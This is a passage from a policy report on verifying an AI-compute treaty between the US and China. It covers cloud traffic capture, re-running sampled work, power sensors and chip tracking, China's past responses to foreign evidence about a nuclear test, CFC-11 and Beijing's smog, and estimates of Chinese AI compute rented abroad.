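The splitter addresses a decades-old problem in arms control. Neither the United States nor China could be sure that a complex chip from the other side had no hidden functions. With the splitter, each side relies on its own electronics, and the only parts both must trust are simple enough to examine under a microscope.

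Cankaya and colleagues leave some large problems to others. Their device is useful only if all data leaving the building passes through it, so someone has to guard against hidden transmitters and unmonitored cables. It also cannot detect a secret data centre elsewhere.

For the Malaysian lease, captured traffic would show whether a cluster was busy on the dates in the invoice, but not who the customer was. A provider that wanted to frame China could run its own job for 90 days and put the Shanghai company's name on the invoice, so traffic capture does not replace the signed receipt.

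### Re-running a sample of the work

Captured traffic also does not show whether the operator has described the work truthfully. Inspectors could check by repeating some of the work. In Cankaya's design, they would do this in a sealed room inside the data centre that holds three small clusters with different hardware and software, one for the operator, one for the inspecting side and one for a third party.

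All three clusters receive the same stored data and check it against the hashes. They reassemble the job, rerun it and compare the results with the original. They also screen the work against the treaty's rules, for example by determining whether the job was training a model or answering queries. A verdict leaves the room only if all three clusters agree, and it is normally little more than a pass.

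Harack and colleagues would send the data to a neutral data centre that the parties had built and secured together. Cankaya does not want confidential data to leave the operator's building, even in encrypted form. Companies may find his plan easier to accept, but it needs a sealed room at each site instead of one shared facility, and each room is another place where secrets could leak.

Repeating AI work exactly is hard because chips round off numbers as they calculate, so the result depends slightly on the order of the sums. Cankaya proposes that operators log everything that affects that order, including the hardware, the software versions and the number of requests the machine handled together. He has written a program that reproduces the output of a small language model in this way, though he has not tried to make it fast.

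Training runs are too long to repeat in full, so inspectors would repeat randomly chosen segments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that an operator that had not done the training might be able to invent intermediate results that pass this test. Researchers have proposed further tests to detect invented results, but they do not yet know which would be enough.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. They let an operator demonstrate that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. Producing one for a language model with 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, took about 13 minutes on one Nvidia A100. That may be fast enough to be useful, because sampling requires so few checks. Cankaya calculates that an operator with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them and, if no proof failed, establish in a day that less than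 0.03% of its queries broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, he expects the same assurance to take ten times as many chips.

### Adding up chips and power

Checking records against an operator's total chip-hours is probably the best way to detect omitted leases. Under compute accounting, an operator that leaves out a lease has to account for those chip-hours some other way. If it reports them as idle time, its power use will be too high for idle chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts when busy and roughly 100 when idle, so hiding the Shanghai company's 10,000 chips would leave about 6 megawatts to explain, continuously for 90 days. The operator could say that its own staff used the chips, but it would then have to produce data for that work too.

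Harack and colleagues also suggest using information about a country's electricity network to look for data centres it has not declared. This would be delicate, because a map of the largest loads on a network would be valuable to an attacker.

In 2025, even detailed power readings could not reliably reveal what kind of work a data centre was doing, but a more recent experiment suggests this is changing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current for more than 23 hours. He fitted a statistical model to the current drawn when the chip was idle or answering queries, and used it to flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches in which the chip was secretly being used to train an AI model. In a day-long test, it detected all 188 hidden training sessions,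 typically within three seconds.

The experiment is encouraging, but it used a single chip and a very small AI model, which is far from the conditions in a real data centre. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them, since a large training run would set off thousands of sensors together. A worse problem is that the method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that if the operator trains a model during that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

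Chip totals are only as accurate as the register they come from. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, so that nobody can secretly assemble thousands of them at an undeclared site. Chips that companies have already bought would be harder to trace.

The same report recommends whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, which need no new technology. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to its GPT-4 model, not counting those at Microsoft who ran the machines. Someone at a provider would probably know if a lease of 10,000 chips was missing from its records, though perhaps only a few people would know who the customer was.

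### What exists and what it would cost

Few of these mechanisms exist in a form that a treaty could use, and the cost figures are mostly targets or rough guesses.

| Mechanism | Maturity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitments | Harack and colleagues call the cryptography very mature | No estimate for billing records, but the computing needed is trivial |
| Certificates signed by chips | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says they still need research | Replacing 4 million insecure chips would cost $120 billion, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* |
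| Traffic capture | A design that nobody has tested in hardware | Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months |
| Re-running work | A demonstration on a small model | Cankaya wants the whole system, including traffic capture, to cost under 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally under 1% |
| Power sensors | Kimpson's test on one chip | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects to need millions of sensors for precise results, or one per server rack for rougher ones |
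| Tracking chips | Feasible for new chips, harder for existing ones | No estimate |

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think that with a concentrated effort, engineers might build and install equipment outside the chips within months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a more cautious forecast, that states will be able to get around the technical checks until research makes substantial progress.

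### Intrusion and third countries

The demands on a data centre would be heavy even if all of this worked. Cankaya's design requires continuous monitoring of who enters the building and which machines they touch. Inspectors would install sensors to detect suspicious radio signals and sounds, and would sometimes take equipment to a laboratory. American and Chinese companies would each have to accept this from inspectors whom the other country trusted.

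Inspecting a data centre in a third country is harder still. In the Malaysian case, the inspectors would need permission from both Malaysia and the American provider. The device on the cables would also hash the traffic of banks and retailers that rent machines there and have nothing to do with the treaty. To re-run the Shanghai company's work, the inspectors would have to put its model and data into a room inside an American company's building. Chinese officials might well prefer to argue over the provider's billing records rather than allow this.

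The technical proposals cover little of this. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their assessment of treaty mechanisms. To persuade countries that host large amounts of AI compute to take part, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using export controls and energy policy to keep chips concentrated in cooperative states. China is unlikely to welcome a treaty that depends on export controls, because the United States is now using them against China.

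Equipment faults can also raise suspicion. A hash may fail to match because someone cheated or because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, and that deterrence would weaken if cheats could always blame faulty equipment. He wants the parties to agree on a procedure for investigating mismatches, but doesn't specify the details.

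### Steps that need no treaty

These are good reasons not to make a treaty wait for the full system, but they do not apply to the cheaper measures. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments start tracking AI chips and keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that later inspections would be less sensitive. Providers could add customer signatures to new contracts. A pilot of traffic capture could begin in a data centre whose owner volunteers, which would avoid most of the problems of a third country.

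The easiest step is probably for cloud providers to commit to their records early. A provider could publish a hash of its billing records every month without revealing anything about its customers or needing a treaty body to receive it. In 1995 Surety, an American company that certifies the dates of digital documents, began printing a weekly hash in the classified pages of the New York Times, where nobody could alter it afterwards. Cloud providers could print theirs in newspapers in Washington, Beijing and Kuala Lumpur.

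The provider would take on little extra legal risk, because American investigators can already demand the underlying records. It could no longer correct mistakes quietly and would have to publish a dated amendment instead.

Waiting weakens the evidence, because nobody can make a commitment retroactively. If a provider first hashes its 2026 records in 2030, it can prove only that they existed in 2030. By then the two governments might be in a dispute over the Malaysian lease, and China would have good reason to ask when the provider had written the records.

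## How China has responded to foreign evidence about itself

China's position in the test-ban talks suggests that it would reject American cloud records, but its conduct has been less consistent. When foreigners have published measurements of what was happening in China, the government has sometimes denied the findings and sometimes sent inspectors to find those responsible. The cases below concern an alleged nuclear test, a banned gas and the smog over Beijing.

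### The alleged nuclear test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). DiNanno said China had disguised its tests by "decoupling", or setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock.

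The main evidence the United States made public came from the treaty's own monitoring system. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said on 23 February that a station in neighbouring Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's old test site, according to the Associated Press's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He compared the event with past explosions and earthquakes, called it a "probable explosion", and said the signals were not typical of mining. Because the data came from the treaty's system, Washington was mainly asking other countries to trust its interpretation of them.

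The treaty organisation, the CTBTO (2026), had already published a statement by its head, Robert Floyd, on the day of DiNanno's speech. Floyd said its monitoring system had detected no event on the day of the alleged test "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. In a second statement on 17 February, about the specific time of 9:18 UTC, Floyd said the system had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below roughly 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which the system can identify a nuclear explosion, so it was "not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence".

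Floyd's two statements are compatible. "No test detected" would clear China only if the system could be expected to recognise a test of that size. Below 500 tonnes it often could not, so Floyd could have made his first statement truthfully whether or not China had set off a small device. In his second, he said explicitly that the data cannot settle the question. In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Osugi (2026) finds it unclear why the organisation took 11 days to mention the events. One possible reason is that journalists first asked about a nuclear test and later about a particular minute.

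NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the same time. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as they tend to be when an explosion pushes outwards on the rock. But a small earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, "I would not say that there's really strong conclusive evidence."

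The signal corresponded to only 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT by NORSAR's estimate, and about 10 by the US State Department's. A 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which Liang summarises, found that a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40. If China used one, the true yield would be:

10 tonnes × 20 to 40 = 200 to 400 tonnes

The German institute SWP argues in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) that such a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. This reasoning is nearly circular, because the yield calculation assumes that China used a cavity to hide a test. Without that assumption, the signal could have come from about ten tonnes of ordinary explosive, or from an earthquake. Underground chemical explosions are legal. The United States set one off on 30 September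 2026 to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

Experts also disagree about the location. SWP places the event beneath the test site and suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing. Osugi notes that the CTBTO's coordinates for the two signals are more than 100 kilometres from the site. The coordinates are also about 60 kilometres apart, which is hard to reconcile with a single cavity, although nobody can locate such weak events precisely from one station.

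Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reanalysed the monitoring system's data for weak signals that resembled past events in the region. He found 30 candidate events over three days, attributed most of them to mining and other industry, and identified no test. Analysts have not reviewed his candidates. Sceptics of the American claim can also point to 1997, when the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish institute PISM.

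### China's reply to the nuclear allegation

China denied the charge and quoted the international body against Washington. On 11 February its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, repeated Floyd's first statement and said it "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). The statement proved much less than Li claimed, but he treated the organisation's findings as authoritative, so China does not reject all outside evidence on principle.

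Floyd's second statement was less convenient for China. On 25 February a reporter from the state-run China Daily asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about it and mentioned the two seismic events. In the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*, she calls the American accusation "unsubstantiated and entirely groundless" and does not discuss the events. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, in *Nuclear Testing*, make the same observation about China's denials in general.

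China also attacked Washington's motives. Shen (2026), in *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment*, told the Conference on Disarmament that the United States wanted an excuse to resume nuclear tests. Shen had some grounds for this claim, since President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others.

China could have answered with data from its own monitoring stations, but Americans accuse it of withholding such data. According to a 2020 State Department report cited by PISM, China had blocked the treaty organisation's access to its seismic sensors. *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (Ashtakala, 2026) says the restrictions continue.

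China has withheld monitoring data before, but nobody has shown publicly that it did so for 22 June 2020, the date of the alleged test. Its stations began sending data only after the CTBTO's then head visited in August 2013, according to the organisation's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data*. In April 2020 a CTBTO spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that transmissions had stopped again in 2018 but had continued without interruption since the end of August 2019. By her account, the known gap ended ten months before the alleged test. Yeaw also complained that China would not allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its test site in Nevada.

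Chinese officials may have been more flexible in private. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on confidential talks about China's arsenal and its compliance with the test ban. Chinese officials denied the tests in those talks too, but the two sides also discussed new verification mechanisms, according to *WSJ*, a summary by the Russian radio station Говорит Москва.

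In October, CNN reported that China had been the first to suggest that the two countries visit each other's nuclear sites (CNA, *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites*, 2026). US and Chinese officials had also informally discussed visits to test sites, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (*美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性*, 2026). Three days after the CNN report, Mao, speaking for China's foreign ministry, said it did not match the facts (Sputnik, *中国外交部回应有关中美官员讨论互访核设施的报道*, 2026). China had earlier declined the Biden administration's invitation to observe the Nevada site. If CNN was right, Beijing will discuss inspection when it is private and mutual, but China's denial makes the report weak evidence of this.

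China has suffered little for refusing to explain the seismic events. Nobody can demand an inspection while the treaty is not in force, and Mukhatzhanova and Alvira were certain that the non-aligned states would not criticise China on the basis of American claims. Admitting a test would have done China far more harm. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the Associated Press that nuclear explosive tests would badly damage China's reputation as a responsible nuclear power. An admission could also have strengthened Washington's legal case for resuming its own tests, because the American moratorium, as SWP explains, allows the United States to do so if another state does.

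SWP treats Beijing's failure to offer a convincing alternative explanation as a reason to take the charge seriously, but it is not a strong one. China could probably have named the mine if the signal came from one, but if the source was a small earthquake, Chinese officials might have been no better able to prove it than the Norwegians.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

China behaved very differently when scientists found that somebody was producing CFC-11, a banned gas once used to make insulating foam. Because CFC-11 damages the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required countries to stop making it by 2010, apart from minor exemptions.

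In *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11*, Montzka and colleagues (2018) reported that atmospheric CFC-11 was declining only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and that the increase probably came from new production in eastern Asia. Montzka worked for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a US government agency.

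The Environmental Investigation Agency, a private campaign group, then approached Chinese foam makers. In *Blowing It* (2018) it reported that 18 companies in ten provinces used CFC-11, mainly because it was cheap and made good foam. Together with measurements of the global atmosphere, which could not identify a factory, the interviews made an innocent explanation unlikely, though they could not establish how much CFC-11 the whole industry was using.

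Rigby and colleagues (2019) narrowed down the source in *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations*. They used monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where levels of the gas rose when the wind blew from polluted areas. They then traced the air back to its origin with computer models of the weather. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher than in 2008–2012, with the increase mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Several models, run by different groups, gave similar results.

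China's environment ministry promised to punish offenders, although it could have called the findings an attack by a rival, since one of the studies came from a US agency and the stations were in two countries allied to the United States. In the summer of 2018 its inspectors checked more than 1,000 companies and found CFC-11 at ten of them. The authorities shut illegal workshops, and a court in Zhejiang province later sentenced the head of a foam company to ten months in prison. The ministry also tightened its monitoring of factories that make carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11.

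The inspectors seized only a tiny fraction of the thousands of tonnes a year that the measurements implied. They may have missed most of the trade, or the producers may have stopped when they heard about the campaign. Either way, emissions fell. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions had dropped by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level of a decade earlier. In a companion study, Park and colleagues (2021) found that eastern China's emissions in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes below their yearly average for 2014–2017. The foreign scientists who had exposed the problem also credited China with the improvement, and their account was more credible than the ministry's own.

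The ministry would have struggled to sustain a denial, because the factories were still emitting and the stations would have kept detecting the emissions month after month. China also had money at stake. The protocol's Multilateral Fund had agreed in 1999 to pay it $150 million to close its CFC production, and was still paying it to phase out other chemicals.

Admitting the problem, on the other hand, did China little harm, because the culprits were private companies that had broken Chinese law and China had no military reason to protect them. The protocol's members did not open a formal non-compliance case against China. They adopted a decision that did not name China, asking their scientific and technical panels to investigate and all countries to share what they knew.

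### The monitor on the embassy roof

In the third case, China objected to the foreign evidence but also copied the method. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing installed an air monitor on its roof and began posting hourly readings on Twitter. The monitor measured PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, which can travel deep into the lungs. The city published figures only for larger particles, and sometimes described the air as acceptable when the embassy's readings were alarming.

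According to a leaked American cable, a Chinese foreign ministry official asked the American embassy in 2009 to stop publishing its air readings because conflicting figures would confuse the public. On 5 June 2012 Wu Xiaoqing, a vice-minister for environmental protection, said publicly that foreign missions that published air readings were breaking Chinese rules and the spirit of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. He also argued that one monitor could not represent a whole city.

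Wu was right about the limits of a single monitor, and no international body had checked the embassy's figures. But the readings turned out to be sound. Statisticians at Peking University reported in 2016 that data from American diplomatic posts in five Chinese cities were consistent with data from nearby government monitors.

By the time Wu objected, China had already decided to publish the same information. Beijing began releasing hourly PM2.5 readings in January 2012, the central government approved a national PM2.5 standard the next month, and 74 cities were reporting by January 2013. Chinese citizens had demanded the data. In late 2011 the property developer Pan Shiyi asked his millions of followers on the social network Weibo whether the government should monitor PM2.5, and the great majority of respondents said yes. Citizens could see the smog themselves, so the authorities would have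 gained little by disputing the embassy's numbers.

Wu's complaint was therefore mainly about who was publishing the readings, much like China's objection to other countries' satellites in the test-ban talks.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal–Agent Problem?* (Greenstone and colleagues, 2022) found that reported concentrations of larger particles in China's air rose by 35% immediately after the central government installed automatic monitors that local officials could not easily manipulate. Local officials had apparently been misleading Beijing as well as the public, so the central government had its own reasons to want better evidence.

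China never fully accepted the US embassy's air-quality readings. During an international summit in Beijing in November 2014, popular smartphone apps followed official orders to stop displaying them. The embassy kept publishing until March 2025, when the State Department ended the programme worldwide, citing its budget. By then China had a large monitoring network of its own. A treaty body that relied on one country's cloud records could lose its evidence just as suddenly and have nothing to replace it.

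### Which case a cloud record resembles

The table compares the three cases with the lease in Malaysia, assuming that Washington found the lease in an export licence file.

| | Alleged nuclear test | CFC-11 | Beijing's air | Malaysian lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside corroboration | An international station, but experts could not determine the cause | Several research groups and a private investigation | Chinese monitors, later | None, unless the customer or a treaty body confirms it |
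| Could China correct the problem without penalty? | No | Largely | Yes | Not if Washington uses the correction for export enforcement |
| Pressure inside China | Little visible | Little | Strong | Probably little |
| Military sensitivity | Very high | None | None | Depends on the customer's work |

Domestic pressure helps to explain why China began publishing PM2.5 readings, but China also responded to the evidence about CFC-11, which few people there were campaigning about, so such pressure cannot have been essential. Nor was it enough that China belonged to the body that supplied the data. In February 2026 its officials quoted a CTBTO statement that helped them, then avoided discussing the next one. The CFC-11 evidence was much harder to avoid because it came from several groups and pointed clearly to a cause.

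Military sensitivity probably mattered most, but this cannot be proved from these cases. The nuclear allegation was the most sensitive of the three, but it also had the weakest evidence, and admitting it would have harmed China most. Any of these differences could explain China's denial. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of four features, because four features that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations, and three cases cover at most three of them.

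The cases are also a biased sample, because public quarrels are over-represented. If an American official raised a problem privately and China fixed it, outsiders would probably never hear about it. Relations between the two governments have worsened since 2012, so a response that was possible then may not be now.

Other episodes suggest that China's response depends partly on the consequences of refusing. In 2022 it let American inspectors examine the audit papers of Chinese companies after Congress had threatened to bar those companies from US stock exchanges. In 1993 it agreed to the search of the *Yin He* when refusing would have left the ship stranded and the accusation unanswered.

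The table doesn't show whether the central government was responsible for each problem, which could be decisive for cloud records. Foam makers had broken Chinese law and local officials had reported false air data, so Beijing could correct both problems by acting against somebody else. A nuclear test would have been Beijing's own decision. If the Shanghai company had hidden its lease from the government, China could fine the company, amend its declaration and present itself as a responsible member of the treaty. If a ministry or the army had ordered the lease, China would be much more likely to deny it.

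It also matters whether the activity can still be measured when the claim is disputed. Scientists could keep measuring CFC-11 and smog, so a false denial would soon have been exposed, but nobody can measure the events of 22 June 2020 again. A lease's computing cannot be observed once the lease has ended, though the contract and payment records remain on file in both countries. Washington would have the best chance of a useful answer if it raised the lease while the chips were still running.

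If the United States published a licence file as proof of Chinese cheating, China would probably deny the charge and attack American motives, much as it did in February 2026. The file would have no outside corroboration, and a correction would expose the company and its provider to punishment. A private inquiry, supported by a receipt signed by the Shanghai company and a promise not to use the answer for export enforcement, would be more like the CFC-11 case. A correction would then be more likely, though three cases are too few to say by how much. The United States would also be unsure which kind of case it faced, because the provider's records rarely show whether a customer is working for the army.

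## Who rents AI computing from whom

Identical reports would expose China more than the United States, because Chinese companies rent far more AI compute abroad than American companies rent from China. Nobody knows either amount precisely. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that an American agency was still working out in August how Chinese AI companies rent chips overseas. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no figure for the computing involved when it announced its rule in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

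Outside researchers have therefore made their own estimates, usually in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's peak speed relative to that of Nvidia's H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

### Estimates of Chinese rentals

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide between 2022 and the end of 2025. King excludes sales to China and to companies that don't rent out computing, which leaves about 16 million, then subtracts the roughly 5 million that leading American AI developers use. A closer look at the smaller buyers reduces the remainder to about 9 million. This limit rules out very little, because Chinese companies could rent all 9 million only if nobody else rented any.

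The lower limit, 670,000, comes from press reports of Chinese companies renting American chips. King thinks the true figure is probably close to that if the reports are accurate. It could easily be higher, because journalists will have missed some leases, but it could also be lower, because some reports describe clusters still under construction.

King's best-known claim is that rented compute could already be increasing China's AI compute by over 60%. The gain is the rented compute divided by what China has without it, so the lower limit gives that result if China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own:

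670,000 ÷ 1,100,000 ≈ 61%

That base is close to the figure implied by an estimate from the research group Epoch AI. It counted allegations of smuggling involving almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and put this at a quarter of the compute China had legally imported or made itself, which implies a little under 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Including smuggled chips in the base makes the gain smaller.

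ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, includes them in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up every source of chips it could identify.

| Source of China's AI compute | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
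| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

By these figures, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents of its own. King's figure of 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would add 37% to that, not 61%, and ChinaTalk's own estimate of rentals would add 56%.

ChinaTalk estimated the rented compute with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range and adds up the results. The inputs included known Chinese projects in Southeast Asia, tender documents for data centres elsewhere, and a multiplier for undiscovered leases, which is necessarily a guess. The largest uncertainty among the known projects was a cluster in Johor, in southern Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk also asked the four largest American cloud providers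 what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say.

In a second article with the same title, Corvino estimated how much computing China needs to train its models and serve their users, and again arrived at about 2.8 million. This agreement supports the total but is weak evidence of how much of that compute is rented, since an overestimate of rentals could offset an underestimate of smuggling.

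### The documented leases

The estimates rest on a few reported deals. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes two. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. The next month Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, made a $1.2 billion deal to use 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud provider, which Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* identifies as Datasection.

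The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China, cites reports of a larger deal in Malaysia, in which ByteDance was using a provider called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani had owned before.

At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the three deals come to about 133,000:

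(2,300 + 15,000 + 36,000) × 2.5 ≈ 133,000

That is a fifth of King's lower limit and 13% of ChinaTalk's estimate. Much of the rest must come from Oracle's cluster and from leases with little or no public documentation.

Tan considers INF Tech's cluster large enough to adjust a leading model but far too small to train a new one. A strict treaty would still have to cover it. At the speed assumed earlier for the Malaysian lease, its 2,300 Blackwell chips would take about five days to pass 10^24 operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

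The table shows how little of the total anyone can assign to a particular kind of provider.

| Provider and location | Evidence of Chinese customers | Published estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|
| US providers in the United States | Probable, but few details | None |
| US providers abroad | Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Johor | None |
| Other providers in Southeast Asia | Aolani and INF Tech deals, about 96,000 H100-equivalents | None |
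| Providers in Japan | Tencent deal, about 37,500 H100-equivalents | None |
| Providers in the Gulf | No documented large lease | None |

Satellite images cannot fill these gaps. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a campus in Johor with an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents, almost as many as King's lower limit for all Chinese rentals. Epoch AI estimated the campus's capacity from satellite and drone images, company statements and the cooling equipment, but lists the chips' owner as unknown. If Chinese companies rent most of the campus, King's lower limit is probably too low.

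Some rented chips may not be where the provider says they are. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, diverted Nvidia chips to China. A researcher could count such a chip twice, once as rented and once as smuggled.

### Why Chinese companies rent in third countries

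Until November 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent advanced chips in the United States and elsewhere. Tan thinks they mostly chose other countries because the US government has more legal and practical ability to gather intelligence at home. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from where the known leases are. If Tan is right, the customers with the most to hide are the least likely to appear in the records that the US government can most easily obtain.

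The preference has limits. Oracle's data centre in Johor is outside the United States, but Oracle is still subject to American orders for its records. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* that ByteDance was a top customer of both Oracle and Google. ByteDance evidently considered access to the chips worth the exposure to American orders.

Export law is why Chinese companies rent computing in Malaysia or Japan instead of building their own clusters there. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that since November 2023 a company headquartered in China has needed a licence for advanced American chips even if its subsidiary and data centre are elsewhere. A foreign owner of the chips could rent them to the same subsidiary without a licence. The restriction therefore led to outside companies holding records of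 Chinese computing that would not exist if the Chinese companies had been free to buy the chips.

Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied on Southeast Asian data centres to train their most advanced models, so foreign records may cover a larger share of China's important training runs than of its chips. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use remote clusters for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data so far. But distance does not seem to be much of an obstacle, since the chips in a training run communicate mainly with one another.

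### Foreign customers of Chinese providers

Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei run cloud businesses abroad. Alibaba has data centres in the United States, Germany, Britain, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Southeast Asia. Tencent has some in the United States, Germany, Japan and Brazil, and Huawei has opened them in Saudi Arabia, South Africa and several Latin American countries. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

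Most of this business probably isn't AI compute. A foreign retailer that hosts its website on Alibaba's servers is a cloud customer, but that hosting would be irrelevant to a treaty about AI chips. No published figure shows how much AI compute American, European or Gulf companies rent from Chinese providers. ChinaTalk says only that American customers could presumably use some of China's compute.

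American companies probably rent little AI computing from Chinese providers. Chinese providers need a licence to install Nvidia's best chips in their foreign data centres, and Tan reports a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export. American companies can also get better chips at home.

American data rules discourage them further. Justice Department rules in force since April 2025 restrict China's access to Americans' health, genetic, location and financial data, and to data related to the US government. Tencent Cloud therefore asks customers whether they plan to store such data. The rules do not ban all business with Tencent, but a company that trains models on Americans' medical records would have a strong reason to use another provider.

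Foreign companies do use some computing inside China. In *"Experts" wrong again*, kdwalmsley, a commentator on China's economy, describes how start-ups across Asia send queries to AI data centres in China, a business known as "token outbound". A signal takes 32.7 milliseconds to make the round trip between Singapore and Shantou, in Guangdong, and the data centres cost less than American ones. The article gives no figure for the volume of this business. The customers are mainly Asian start-ups running finished models, so Beijing would learn almost nothing about American AI development from reports on them.

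American cloud brands in China are a partial exception. Microsoft explains in a white paper that a Chinese company, 21Vianet, operates its Azure cloud there as a separate system and signs the contracts with customers. An American manufacturer that uses Azure in Shanghai is therefore in 21Vianet's records. This gives China some information about American companies' operations there. It also means that Microsoft's contracts reveal less about computing inside China than someone might expect from the Azure brand.

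### What equal reports would reveal

If cloud providers in every country reported, China would learn more about American companies from European providers than from Alibaba. In October 2025 the British company Nscale agreed to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at sites in Europe and the United States. If each GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, the contract covers the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s.

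The next table compares what each side would reveal. It uses ChinaTalk's figures for China and King's figure of 16 million for American companies, which leaves out some American chip owners.

| Who reports | About whom | AI compute covered (H100-equivalents) | Share of that country's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All foreign providers | Chinese companies | 1.03 million (600,000–1.8 million) | 36% (25–50%) |
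| US providers only | Chinese companies | No figure | Less than 36% |
| Chinese providers | American companies | No figure | Probably well under 1% |
| European, Japanese and Gulf providers | American companies | No total; about 500,000 in the Nscale contract | At least 3% once Nscale has delivered |

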